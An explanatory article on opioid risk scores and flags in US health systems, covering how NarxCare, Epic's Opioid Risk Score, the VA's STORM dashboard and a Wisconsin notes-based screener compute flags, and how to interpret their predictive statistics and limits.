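# Opioid risk prediction in health systems and the ethics of flagging patients

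## What is an opioid risk flag, and how does it differ from a diagnosis?

An opioid risk flag is an alert or coloured mark that appears on a patient's record when a computed score passes a chosen threshold. The score estimates how likely the patient is to overdose on opioids or develop opioid use disorder (OUD), the diagnostic term doctors now prefer to "addiction". In the United States, record software and state prescription databases produce these scores automatically, and most research on them is also American. A flag can lead to a patient receiving addiction treatment or naloxone, which reverses an overdose, but it can also lead to them losing the medicine that controls their pain.

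Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) is the guide to a commercial platform that turns state prescription records into scores. Its sample patient received controlled drugs from six prescribers and four pharmacies in the past 60 days, and prescriptions from different prescribers overlapped on 17 of those days. The software condenses two years of such records into one score, 632. The first two digits are a weighted average of how the patient's prescriptions rank against those of other people in the state's database, and the last digit is the number of active opioid prescriptions. Only about 1% of patients in the state whose data Bamboo Health used score 600 or more, so 632 is high, though a reader could easily take it for a middling result.

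The clinician sees the number near the top of a report, often inside the patient's electronic health record (EHR). A graph below it shows opioid prescriptions as red bars and overlaps between them as darker patches. Lists of the drugs, prescribers and pharmacies follow.

None of this establishes that the patient has misused any medication. The database records what pharmacies dispensed, and Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that it does not show how the patient uses the drugs. These figures could come from someone collecting tablets to sell, or from someone who broke a leg and got short prescriptions from whoever was on duty in an emergency department, a surgical team and a rehabilitation clinic. The dose does not show which explanation is right either. The patient received 1,640 morphine milligram equivalents (a unit that converts each opioid to the morphine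 dose of equal strength) in 60 days, or about 27 a day, which is modest for someone in chronic pain. Bamboo Health notes that quite different patterns can give the same score, and tells clinicians never to use the score as the sole reason for giving or refusing a drug.

### Misuse, dependence, overdose and OUD

Opioids are drugs that dull pain by acting on opioid receptors in the brain and body. They include prescription medicines such as oxycodone and morphine, as well as heroin and illegally made fentanyl. People often confuse four terms for problems related to opioid use in conversation, and sometimes in medical records. The definitions below follow *Commonly Used Terms*, a glossary from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

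Misuse means taking a prescription drug in any way a doctor did not direct. A man with a strained back who takes two oxycodone tablets left over from his wife's dental surgery has misused an opioid, even though he is not dependent, has not overdosed, and shows no sign of a disorder.

Dependence means the body has adjusted to regular use of a drug, so stopping causes unpleasant symptoms. A woman who has taken morphine exactly as prescribed for three years may well sweat and cramp if she misses a day. She may also have developed tolerance, a weaker response to the same dose, but neither dependence nor tolerance is misuse.

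An overdose is an injury from taking too much of a drug. A patient who follows the label exactly can overdose on the first evening if the pharmacy dispenses tablets that are too strong.

Opioid use disorder (OUD) is a problematic pattern of opioid use that causes significant impairment or distress. CDC's *Opioid Use Disorder* lists the 11 criteria that clinicians apply, adapted from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. They include craving, taking more than intended, failed attempts to cut down, neglect of work or family, and continued use despite harm. Meeting two criteria within a year is enough for a diagnosis. Two or three indicate mild OUD, four or five moderate, and six or more severe. A man who takes his tablets only on bad days and never exceeds the prescribed dose could meet the definition without misuse, dependence or overdose if he craves them, has repeatedly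 failed to cut down, and is distressed by this.

Tolerance and withdrawal are also on the list, but they do not count for a person who takes opioids solely under appropriate medical supervision. Without that exception, a large share of the patients on long-term opioid therapy (opioids prescribed for months or years, usually for chronic pain) would meet two criteria, enough for a diagnosis, simply because their bodies had responded normally to the drug.

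Opioid misuse is also far more common than serious opioid use disorder (OUD). Rostam-Abadi, Liebschutz and colleagues report that most of the 8.9 million Americans with opioid misuse have mild symptoms of OUD or none. These people may still be at higher risk of overdose or of a more severe disorder later. A tool built to predict overdose and one built to predict an OUD diagnosis can therefore rate the same patient quite differently without either being wrong.

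### Diagnosis, questionnaire, score, flag and note

To find out whether the patient with a score of 632 had OUD, a clinician would have to ask whether they crave the drug, whether they have tried to stop, and whether their work has suffered. A prescription database doesn't contain this information. CDC treats database findings as one possible reason for concern before diagnosis, along with the patient's own worries, their behaviour and drug test results. The clinician then goes through the diagnostic criteria with the patient.

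A screening questionnaire can also produce an opioid risk flag, but it depends on what the patient chooses to disclose. The patient answers set questions, someone adds up the points, and the total determines the patient's risk group. The patient at least knows that the screening took place, whereas a patient with a computed score may never learn that it exists.

Strictly speaking, a risk score estimates how likely a patient is to have a stated outcome within a stated time. The 632 hardly qualifies, since it ranks past exposure to opioids and does not estimate a probability. NarxCare reports can also show a separate Overdose Risk Score. The *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019) advertised models that calculate a patient's risk of outcomes "including overdose and addiction". Bamboo Health now says that the Overdose Risk Score does not predict whether anyone will die of an overdose, and only compares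 a patient's prescriptions with those of people who did. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already found that public documents conflicted on the score's purpose, with marketing materials describing the scores as a way to raise awareness and user guides recommending particular actions for particular score ranges. Despite any disclaimers, a busy clinician who sees "Overdose Risk Score" beside a patient's name will probably read it as a prediction.

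A flag marks patients whose score passes a threshold that somebody has to choose. For the alerts that appear alongside NarxCare, the official who runs the state's database chooses it. If the official lowers the threshold, more patients get flags, even though nothing about those patients has changed. A flag also carries less information than the score, because a patient just over the threshold gets the same flag as one far above it.

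A clinician may also note suspected misuse in the chart. Unlike a score, the note draws on a real encounter, but it can be vague or mistaken. *I Am Reluctant to Continue, Yet Know She Could Go into Withdrawal*, an analysis of outpatient clinicians' written requests for specialist advice on opioids, found errors in both directions. One clinician reported that a patient "was eating them like candy" but never used the word misuse. Another treated cannabis use as a possible sign that a patient was passing prescribed opioids to other people. Anyone who later reads the chart, or any program that scans it, relies on these judgments, including their errors and omissions.

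### From paper questionnaires to automatic scores

The best-known questionnaire is the Opioid Risk Tool, a short form on which patients report their age, family and personal history of substance abuse, any sexual abuse before adolescence, and certain psychiatric conditions. A total of 0 to 3 points means low risk, 4 to 7 moderate, and 8 or more high. Webster and Webster (2005), in *Predicting Aberrant Behaviors in Opioid-Treated Patients*, gave the form to 185 new patients at one pain clinic in Salt Lake City and followed them for 12 months.

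The weights differ by sex, with odd results. Suppose a 40-year-old woman has attention deficit disorder (2 points) and depression (1), had a parent who abused alcohol (1), and was sexually abused as a child (3). With 1 point for her age, she scores 8, which is high-risk, even if she has never misused any substance. A man with identical answers scores 7, which is moderate, because childhood sexual abuse adds no points for men and a family history of alcohol abuse adds 3.

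Of the 44 high-risk patients, 40 later showed at least one "aberrant behavior", and 17 of the 18 low-risk patients showed none. The other 123 patients, two-thirds of the clinic's intake, were in the moderate group, of whom 28% did. The outcome was loosely defined. Any one behavior on the list was enough, and the list included cancelled appointments, lost prescriptions and requests for an early refill as well as forged prescriptions and overdoses. Webster and Webster conceded that patients who are not abusing opioids may do some of these things. They had set the weights beforehand, from clinical experience and the literature, and had too few patients to check each one. Lynn Webster, who helped set the weights and was the clinic's medical director, also recorded the outcomes.

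The study was a promising first test, at a single clinic, of a form that predicts trouble with a prescription rather than a diagnosis. This Changed My Practice, a Canadian education site for clinicians, describes a later review of tools for predicting prescription OUD. Two of the 31 studies met the review's quality standards, and the Opioid Risk Tool performed extremely poorly. Webster, the tool's author, has since objected to its misuse. In *Another Look at the Opioid Risk Tool*, he reports that a doctor refused a woman opioids, apparently because she had disclosed childhood sexual abuse on the form.

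Prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs) are state databases of dispensed controlled drugs that prescribers and pharmacists can consult. The Salt Lake City clinic already checked them where it could, before a patient's first visit and every six months afterwards. States began collecting prescription records long before that. New York did so briefly from 1918, and California has run a program continuously since 1939, originally inside a Bureau of Narcotic Enforcement. Oklahoma began collecting the data electronically in 1991. All 50 states now have a PDMP, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards' overview *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2025), though Missouri's statewide program began operating only in December 2023. State law often requires clinicians to check the database before they prescribe.

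Once the prescriptions and the charts were electronic, software could score every patient without a form. Three systems recur in the American research:

- NarxCare, Bamboo Health's platform, turns PDMP data into scores for drug use and overdose risk. The company says that more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use it.
- The Epic Opioid Risk Score, which Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested in three health systems, comes with the record software of the company Epic and predicts an OUD diagnosis or overdose within a year.
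- The Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) is the US Veterans Health Administration's dashboard. As *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout* describes it, the underlying model draws on health records to predict overdose- or suicide-related events and deaths among patients with opioid prescriptions.

### Why health systems want flags

Buprenorphine and methadone are the main effective medicines for opioid use disorder (OUD), but many people who need them are never offered them. Mann and Martin (2026) reported for NPR, in *Most U.S. doctors avoid treating patients with addiction, leaving millions vulnerable*, that most US doctors, nurses and other health workers turn away many patients with alcohol or drug addiction without offering medication. Few primary care clinicians screen for OUD, according to Bart, Borgert-Spaniol and colleagues (2026) in *Primary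 care clinicians' perspectives on an electronic health record-integrated clinical decision support*. An automatic prompt looks like an inexpensive way to increase screening. It does less to increase treatment, because a clinician who will not treat addiction can ignore the flag or, worse, respond by sending the patient elsewhere.

Clinicians also see misuse that they do not record. Robert Hurley and colleagues published a survey of 1,470 primary care clinicians in *JAMA Health Forum* in November 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *Primary Care Professionals See More Opioid Misuse Than They Record* (2026), 87.3% of the clinicians had recognised opioid misuse in at least one patient in the past year, while 61.2% had documented it in the EHR. The gap was similar for physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Overall, 80.9% named at least one barrier to recording misuse. Concerns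 about stigma and the patient's experience were the most common kind (55.1%), ahead of workflow and time (49.8%). The most common single reason was fear of stigmatising the patient (38.5%).

These percentages count clinicians, not patients. A doctor who saw misuse in ten people and recorded it in one could presumably answer yes to both questions, so the survey cannot show what share of misuse goes unrecorded. It also relies on clinicians' memories, which were not checked against the charts. The survey does suggest that some omissions are deliberate. If a clinician leaves misuse out of the chart to protect a patient, software may still add a flag there.

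Missing entries also affect the software, because many models use the diagnosis codes that clinicians enter to identify problems. Zitu, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Opioid Safety Surveillance from Clinical Text*, cite a validation study in which codes identified only 56% of expert-confirmed opioid misuse cases in an emergency department, and 31% among patients who were later admitted to the hospital. *A Comparison of Veterans with Problematic Opioid Use*, a study from the Washington, DC area, found that codes and written notes identify different patients. It suggests that clinicians may hesitate to enter an OUD code when patients worry about keeping a government job.

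Software that reads clinical notes can recover some of what the codes miss. Zitu and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of such software and recommend using it to show clinicians possible cases, along with the passages that raised the concern, but leaving the diagnosis to the clinician.

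## How is a flag computed from a patient's records?

Before software can flag a patient, its developers have to choose which patients to score, what outcome to predict, which records to use, how much weight to give each record, what score triggers a flag and what to show the clinician. The software then calculates the scores every night, or every time someone opens a chart.

### Patients, outcome and look-back period

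Jodie Trafton, who worked on the Veterans Health Administration's STORM dashboard, discussed these choices in AcademyHealth's *Real World Risk Prediction in Learning Health Systems* (2020), a webinar for health researchers. Her team had already built software that listed the recommended precautions for patients on opioids. Doctors liked it but wanted to know which patients to put first, because the precautions took time.

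The team started with everyone who had an opioid prescription in the 2010 fiscal year and everyone treated for OUD that year. The model predicted well in the first group but poorly in the second. Almost everyone with OUD was at high risk, and little in their records distinguished those who would come to harm from the rest.

The team defined the outcome as an overdose or a suicide-related event by the end of the following fiscal year. They first modelled overdose and suicide separately, but the models were very similar, so they merged the two to make the tool easier to use. As a result, a doctor cannot tell from a high STORM score which of the two to worry about.

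Developers also need a dividing date, with inputs taken from records before it and the outcome measured after it. In *Wisdom of the CROUD*, Reps, Cepeda and Ryan (2020) used the date of a patient's first opioid prescription and predicted diagnoses over the next 365 days. If later information gets into the inputs, the model will look better on old data than it can be in a clinic, where that information isn't available yet. Developers also choose how far back the inputs go. A long look-back period picks up an overdose from years ago, but it also keeps counting old prescriptions against a patient whose treatment has since changed.

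### Inputs that predict harm without causing it

STORM's developers first included the recommended precautions among the inputs and found that nearly all of them were associated with a higher risk of harm, because clinicians were taking them mostly with patients they already worried about. If these inputs had stayed in, a patient's estimated risk would have gone up when a doctor followed the guideline, so the developers removed them.

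The remaining inputs also require careful interpretation. Some antidepressants and anticonvulsants that doctors prescribe for pain were also associated with higher risk in STORM's data. The drugs may add to sedation, or their use may simply indicate that a patient is depressed or has uncontrolled pain. Stopping one of these drugs would lower the patient's score but might not make the patient safer.

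### Working out a score

Logistic regression is the standard way to turn inputs into a probability. The model first adds up the inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as 1 for a diagnosis of depression and 0 for none. Each b is the weight for that fact, and b₀ is the starting value for a patient with none of them. A second formula converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

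p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights that best match what happened to past patients.

An invented patient, a 58-year-old veteran, takes oxycodone for his back. He has major depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and he went to an emergency department once this year. STORM's published weights for these are 0.61, 0.34 and 0.72. The starting value of −5 is also invented, and the example leaves out his medicines, his region and several other terms in the real model. His total is −5 + 0.61 + 0.34 + 0.72 = −3.33, which gives a probability of about 3.5%. A past overdose or suicide-related event would add 2.62 and raise his risk to about 33%. For a patient with none of the other three risk factors, the same 2.62 would raise the risk from 0.7% to only 8.5%.

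A factor strongly linked to risk in the raw figures can still have a small weight if it adds little to a prediction based on the rest of the record. In the raw figures, patients who had been through detoxification had 18.5 times the odds of an overdose or suicide-related event, yet the weight for detoxification is only 0.06, which multiplies the odds by 1.06. Most of these patients presumably also had diagnoses and hospital stays already included in the model, which has a separate term for detoxification combined with inpatient treatment.

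More elaborate methods can capture combinations of factors that a simple sum misses. STORM's developers tried several, but these performed about as well as logistic regression. The developers kept logistic regression because clinicians knew and trusted it, and because the department's database could easily rerun it every night.

### From score to flag

Whether the invented veteran gets a flag at 3.5% depends on the threshold. At 5% he does not, and at 3% he does.

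STORM flags patients by rank instead. The Veterans Health Administration first required case reviews (documented reviews by clinicians from several disciplines) for the 1% of patients with the highest scores, and later for the top 5%, according to *Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) Shows Promise* (2022), a profile from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Ranking keeps the workload predictable, but it makes one patient's flag depend on everyone else's scores. It also groups patients with very different predicted risks. In the original data, the 1,000 highest-scoring patients had an average predicted risk of 58%, while the top 100,000 averaged 12%.

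Developers can make an alert depend on conditions other than the patient's risk. *Design and development of a machine-learning-driven opioid overdose risk prediction tool* (Nguyen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at the University of Florida that predicts overdose within three months. Every two weeks it scores adults who have had an opioid prescription in the past year and have a clinic appointment coming up. The alert interrupts a doctor who tries to sign an opioid order without naloxone for a high-risk patient, unless the doctor has seen the same alert for that patient in the past 12 months, so the absence of an alert doesn't mean that the patient's risk is low.

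The wording also matters. Family doctors and internists who tried early versions warned that the words "high risk" could prompt an immediate referral to addiction services. One doctor, shown a message that a patient's risk was ten times higher, asked, "higher than what?" The doctors preferred plain frequencies, such as 1 in 200.

### Four designs compared

The three systems that recur in the American research, and a screener at the University of Wisconsin's hospital, made these choices quite differently.

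| Tool | Inputs | Outcome | Time horizon | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarxCare Overdose Risk Score | Dispensed controlled drugs, prescribers and pharmacies | Unintentional overdose death | None stated | Number from 000 to 999 |
| Epic Opioid Risk Score | Health record data | OUD diagnosis or overdose, in patients without diagnosed OUD | 12 months | Score, grouped into low or high risk |
| STORM | Diagnoses, prescriptions, hospital and emergency visits, past overdoses and suicide-related events | Overdose or suicide-related event | One year | Percentage risk, with risk factors and suggested precautions |
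| Wisconsin screener | Clinical notes from the first 24 hours in hospital | Opioid misuse | Present | Alert that recommends an addiction consultation |

NarxCare and STORM weigh opioid dose very differently. Dose counts heavily in NarxCare, which uses little other information. In STORM, a high daily dose, equal to 120 milligrams of morphine, raises the estimated risk only about as much as a diagnosis of PTSD or alcohol use disorder. A patient on a high, stable dose with no psychiatric history could easily have an alarming score in NarxCare and an unremarkable one in STORM.

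### NarxCare's published and unpublished parts

Anyone can check the arithmetic behind the sample patient's score of 632, because Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) sets it out. The software counts prescribers, pharmacies, opioid dose, sedative dose and days of overlapping prescriptions over the past 60 days, six months, one year and two years. It converts each count into a rank from 0 to 99 and then averages the four periods. The sample patient's averages are 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedatives and 57 for overlaps. The weights are 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2:

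(77 × 1 + 61 × 1 + 84 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 57 × 2) ÷ 8 = 63

The patient has two active opioid prescriptions, so the score's last digit is 2. Sedatives also count towards the opioid score. If the patient also took sedatives at a level that ranked 80, and nothing else changed, the score would be 732. A patient who takes sedatives but has never received an opioid can have an opioid score above zero. Bamboo Health includes sedatives to remind clinicians that the two kinds of drug are dangerous together.

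NarxCare also shows alerts based on fixed rules. Unless a state substitutes its own rules, the alerts mark patients who had more than five prescribers in any 365 days, used more than four pharmacies in any 90 days, or both averaged more than 40 morphine milligram equivalents a day over two years and exceeded 100 at some point. The sample patient triggers the first rule, with 15 prescribers in a year, but not the third, because the average dose over two years was only about 10 a day.

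The Overdose Risk Score is calculated separately, using logistic regression. Bamboo Health trained the original version on more than 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who died between 2013 and 2016 and whose autopsies attributed their deaths to unintentional overdose. It compared them with 500,000 patients of similar age and the same sex who took controlled drugs and did not die of an overdose. Because the researchers chose how many survivors to include, the proportion of deaths in the data differs from the proportion among real patients. The model can therefore rank people by risk, but its raw output isn't a patient's actual chance of dying. In the training data, people who scored 600 to 699 had about 19 times the odds of a fatal overdose as people who scored below 200, but a clinician can't use that ratio alone to work out how likely a patient is to die.

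*Comparison of NarxCare® Baseline Predictive Features with Reconstructed Feature Sets*, a supplement to a study that tried to rebuild the score, lists eight published inputs:

- total opioid dose in the past year
- total opioid dose in the past two years
- total opioid dose from more than a year ago, including medicines for OUD
- total sedative dose from more than a year ago
- the number of prescriptions above 120 morphine milligram equivalents a day in the past two years
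- the number of opioid prescribers in the past 180 days
- the number of opioid prescribers in the past two years
- the number of pharmacies that filled opioid or sedative prescriptions in the past two years

Because of the third item, taking buprenorphine for OUD could add to a patient's measured opioid exposure. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare & the Overdose Risk Score* (2023) announced a new version with "a different approach" to these medicines, more emphasis on recent prescriptions and a display of the main factors behind each score. Bamboo Health now says that the score has ten inputs and that it shares these and their weights with its clients, who do not include the patients it scores.

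The company's own descriptions have added to the confusion. In a 2019 product sheet, the company, then called Appriss Health, said that its risk scores drew on data from outside the prescription databases. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) quoted promotional material that mentioned medical claims, health records and criminal justice data. The company told the magazine that it had built the score to accept such data but that no state had chosen to add any. It now says that NarxCare has never contained such data. That may well be true of the data the company adds, but WIRED noted that some states put drug convictions into the prescription database itself.

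Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the Overdose Risk Score from its published inputs, using California's prescription database and a national set of insurance claims. None of their models came close to the precision that Bamboo Health reports. The researchers suggest that the company may use undisclosed inputs or processing steps, or that information about the outcome leaked into its training data. But the company's score is meant to predict overdose deaths, while their models predicted who would receive medication for OUD (with the California data) and diagnosis codes for opioid-related harm (with the claims). That difference alone could explain the gap in precision, and outsiders can't tell without the company's full model and data.

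### Who falls outside the Epic score

Epic's model counts a new OUD diagnosis as an outcome, so it leaves out everyone who already has one. Stephanie Hooker, who led the study of the score in three health systems, called this exclusion the score's main problem in *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, an article in the drug policy magazine Filter. People with OUD are among the patients most likely to overdose. In STORM's data, an OUD diagnosis was associated with eight times the odds of an overdose or suicide-related event.

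Hooker suggested separate models for the two outcomes. A health system could then estimate overdose risk in people with OUD, although STORM's problems with the same group suggest that the estimates might not distinguish very well between those at higher and lower risk.

Epic built the model in 2019 with records from 2015 to 2018. It set the threshold so that only about one in ten patients flagged as high-risk would go on to have an event. Hooker thought this would cause too many false alarms for a busy clinic. She also pointed out that health records contain little about a patient's social circumstances, which may matter more than the facts that are easy to extract.

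### STORM's nightly estimate

STORM draws on a much fuller record than NarxCare. Each night its software collects new data from the Veterans Health Administration's medical centres and recalculates the risk of every patient with an active opioid prescription. The dashboard shows each patient's risk as a percentage, the facts that raised it, precautions the patient has not yet had, and upcoming appointments where someone could offer them.

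The nightly update refreshes the patient's data but leaves the model's weights unchanged. McElfresh and colleagues called for a newer version in 2023, reporting that the developers had refitted the model only once, to data on patients from 2014 and 2015. Death records reach the developers about two years late, so even a newly fitted model reflects a slightly earlier drug supply.

### Detecting misuse from clinical notes

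The Wisconsin screener looks for patients who are misusing opioids now. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The software gathers every note that staff write in a patient's first 24 hours in hospital and translates the phrases into codes from a standard medical vocabulary, with separate codes for "heroin misuse" and "history of heroin misuse". A neural network, a model that learns from combinations of inputs rather than giving each a single fixed weight, then uses the codes to calculate a probability of opioid misuse. If the probability reaches 0.05, an alert appears when a clinician opens the chart and recommends a consultation with the hospital's addiction specialists.

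The hospital ran the software without the part that recognises negation, so a note that a patient denies using heroin could produce the same code as a note that the patient uses it. The network has to use the other codes to distinguish the two.

The threshold of 0.05 is the lowest score that triggers an alert, so flagged patients can score much higher. In earlier validation, about three-quarters of the patients above the threshold were misusing opioids, according to the screening answers the researchers used as their standard. The threshold would produce about 26 alerts for every 1,000 hospital patients, which the addiction specialists thought they could handle.

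The network learned from more than 50,000 patients who had answered a drug screening questionnaire and follow-up questions about opioids. Those answers described the patients' drug use at the time, so the screener detects current misuse rather than predicting future misuse. A clinician who gets a Wisconsin alert can ask the patient about it and may have a fairly good answer within minutes. There is no comparable way to check an estimate that a patient has a 12% risk of overdose or suicide over the next year, which may still be right even if the patient is well a year later.

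In the data used to train the detection network, patients who misused opioids but denied it on the questionnaire were recorded as not misusing them. The network therefore partly learned to recognise patients who admit to misuse.

### When the recorded outcome stands in for the real one

Most developers can't observe the outcome they care about, so they train the model to predict a proxy, something in the records that roughly tracks that outcome. The model then learns the proxy's flaws too.

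Recorded OUD is the most common example. Suppose two clinics of the same size each have 100 patients with OUD. Doctors at the first ask about it routinely and record 60 diagnoses, while doctors at the second record 20. A model trained on these records will assign three times the risk to patients like those at the first clinic, although the real rate is the same and the second clinic has more undiagnosed patients who need someone to notice them. If doctors diagnose some groups of patients more readily than others, the model will reproduce that difference too.

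The codes can also be too broad. Reps and colleagues described their outcome as a proxy for OUD. It included recorded opioid abuse, opioid dependency and "unspecified drug abuse", so a patient whose only problem was cocaine could have counted as a case.

A flag can even affect whether its prediction is counted as correct. If clinicians question flagged patients more closely, they'll find more OUD in that group, and each new diagnosis will count as a successful prediction. An equally ill patient without a flag may go undiagnosed and be counted as a correct negative.

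Receiving medication for OUD is an even weaker proxy. Wang and colleagues had to use it with the California data, where about 1% of patients qualified, because prescription databases contain no diagnoses. The proxy misses people with untreated OUD. It also misses many patients who get methadone from specialised clinics, because confidentiality rules often keep those doses out of the database. Doctors sometimes prescribe buprenorphine and methadone for pain, so the proxy can also include people who don't have OUD. A model trained this way may be good at finding people already in care, rather than the untreated people a health system most needs to find.

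Some developers choose an outcome that the database records directly. *Evaluating the validity and performance of a modifiable prediction model* concerns a model that predicts whether a patient newly started on opioids will become a long-term user. Developers can identify long-term use from prescription records without relying on a diagnosis, but it isn't necessarily harmful, because for some patients in chronic pain it means the treatment is working.

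Overdose death is the least ambiguous outcome, especially when an autopsy confirms the cause, but it is now less closely linked to prescriptions. Bamboo Health acknowledges that illegal opioids, which no prescription database records, became a much larger cause of overdose deaths after the period covered by its original training data. The drugs its score counts are now less likely to be involved in the deaths it was designed to predict.

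## How often are flagged patients the ones who come to harm?

In the first outside test of the Epic Opioid Risk Score, about 7% of flagged patients were diagnosed with opioid use disorder (OUD) or had an opioid overdose within a year. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of Epic’s risk of opioid abuse and overdose model*, followed 704,764 primary care patients with no OUD diagnosis for 12 months, starting between April 2021 and December 2022. Filter reported that the patients attended 92 clinics in rural Pennsylvania, along the border between Minnesota and North Dakota, and in Minneapolis. Of all the patients followed, 2,362 (0.34%) were diagnosed with OUD or had an opioid overdose during the year.

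Epic's software had flagged only 185 of those 2,362 patients. Anson, in *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*, a news report on the study, puts the total number flagged at 2,665, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction. (The study's abstract counts four more event-free patients, which is too many for its stated total.)

| | Event within 12 months | No event | Total |
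|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 185 | 2,480 | 2,665 |
| Not flagged | 2,177 | 699,922 | 702,099 |
| Total | 2,362 | 702,402 | 704,764 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) comes from the top row. Of the 2,665 flagged patients, 6.9% had an event and 93.1% did not. Sensitivity comes from the first column. Of the 2,362 patients who had an event, the software had flagged 7.8% and missed 92.2%. The two pairs of percentages are easy to mix up because they are so close. Anson gives 92.2% as the false positive rate among high-risk patients, but that figure is the share of events the software missed.

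Flagged patients were still about 21 times as likely to have an event as the average patient (6.9% versus 0.34%). Some of the 2,480 apparent false alarms may also have been patients with OUD that nobody diagnosed within the year, which would make the true PPV somewhat higher.

When an outcome is this rare, overall accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is almost no help in judging whether a tool can find the people who will have it. The software looks much better on this measure, which works out at 99.3%, but a program that never flagged anyone would have been right about 99.7% of these patients. The reassuring statistic that 99.7% of unflagged patients had no event is just as little help.

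### Why a good C-statistic can go with low sensitivity

Hooker and colleagues also found a C-statistic of 0.815, which they call excellent. This means that about four times out of five, a randomly chosen patient who had an event would have a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't.

A clinic has to pick a few patients out of hundreds of thousands, nearly all of whom will be fine, which is harder than choosing between two patients. With a C-statistic of 0.815, a patient who will have an event scores below 18.5% of event-free patients on average, or about 130,000 people in this study. Epic's threshold produced only 2,665 flags.

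The low sensitivity is roughly what one would expect from the C-statistic and the threshold. If the scores of patients with and without events form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, a C-statistic of 0.815 fixes the distance between the curves. Only 0.35% of event-free patients score above Epic's threshold, so about 7.7% of patients with events would score above it. The observed figure was 7.8%. The low sensitivity therefore seems to result from Epic setting a very high threshold on a score that separates patients moderately well, rather than from the score malfunctioning in these clinics.

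The C-statistic also doesn't depend on how common the outcome is. Removing half of the event-free patients from the data at random would leave the C-statistic the same but raise the PPV from 6.9% to about 13%, because there would be half as many false alarms.

The C-statistic also doesn't show whether the estimated risks are too high or too low. Halving every patient's estimate would leave the order of the patients, and so the C-statistic, unchanged. Researchers check the size of the estimates separately and call this calibration. Hooker and colleagues found that Epic's score was poorly calibrated and that its estimates were too low for the patients who had events.

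### Working out PPV from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the outcome. A tool flags some patients who have it, in proportion to its sensitivity, and some who don't, in proportion to 1 minus its specificity. PPV is the first group divided by both groups together:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

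With Epic's score, about 26 in every 100,000 patients are flagged and come to harm (0.0783 × 0.00335), while about 352 are flagged and do not (0.00353 × 0.99665). That means 26 of the 378 flagged patients come to harm, or 6.9%, as in the table.

The same calculation is easier to do in odds. The odds of an event among flagged patients equal the odds among all patients multiplied by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). This multiplier, the likelihood ratio, measures how much a flag should change a clinician's estimate. Epic's ratio is about 22. Before a flag, the odds of an event are about 1 to 297, and after it they are about 1 to 13.

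The PPV in these clinics was below Epic's target of about one in ten, and the margin of error (6.0% to 7.9%) excludes 10%. A difference in prevalence could explain the gap. With a likelihood ratio of 22, the PPV would reach 10% if 0.5% of patients had an event, compared with 0.34% here. A health system can therefore buy a tool that performed as advertised elsewhere and get a larger share of false alarms because its patients are at lower risk.

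Prevalence also helps explain why the Wisconsin screener, which looks for current misuse among hospital patients, had a PPV of about 75%.

### NarxCare's published 75%

Bamboo Health published a PPV of 75% for the original version of its Overdose Risk Score, with a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 81%. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the score from its published inputs, their models had PPVs between 1% and 32%.

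How common the outcome is in the sample can explain most of the gap, without undisclosed inputs or leaked data. The company's sensitivity and specificity give a likelihood ratio of 3 (0.57 ÷ 0.19), which produces a PPV of 75% only if half the people in the sample have the outcome. If 5,000 of 10,000 people died of an overdose, the tool flags 2,850 of them and 950 survivors, so the PPV is 75%. If only 100 died, it flags 57 of them and 1,881 survivors, and the PPV is 2.9%. This calculation uses the published figures, but neither Bamboo Health nor Wang and colleagues report it.

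But the company's training data contained about one death for every 100 survivors. According to a table in Bamboo Health's document, even in the highest score band, from 800 to 999, only 32 of the 224 people (14%) had died. No threshold could have produced a PPV of 75% in that sample.

Bamboo Health's published negative predictive value (the share of unflagged people who don't have the outcome) is 66%, which also fits a sample split evenly between deaths and survivors. Such a sample would produce about 65%, while a sample with one death per 100 survivors would produce more than 99%. The company most likely calculated these statistics on a balanced subset of its data, or weighted the deaths to count as much as the survivors. Both methods are common for rare outcomes, but the document mentions neither, and a reader would naturally take 75% to mean that three in four high-scoring patients will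 die of an overdose.

Wang and colleagues tested their models on data in which the outcome was much less common. It occurred in about 1% of patients in the California prescription data and about 11% of those in the insurance claims. The table compares the results that NarxCare's published sensitivity and specificity would give at each prevalence with those of Wang and colleagues' logistic regression, the method closest to NarxCare's.

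| Share of patients with the outcome | PPV implied by NarxCare's published figures | PPV of the rebuilt model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | Not tested |
| 11% (claims) | 27% | 20% |
| 1% (California) | 3% | 2% |

Once prevalence is equal, the gap shrinks from 75% versus 2% to 3% versus 2%. The remaining difference could be real, since the rebuilt models had likelihood ratios of a little over 2, compared with 3 for NarxCare. But the rebuilt models also predicted outcomes other than overdose death, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the comparison. The company also measured its figures on the data it had used to train the model, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. In the claims data, the best of the researchers' more elaborate models reached 32%, higher than the 27% that NarxCare's figures imply.

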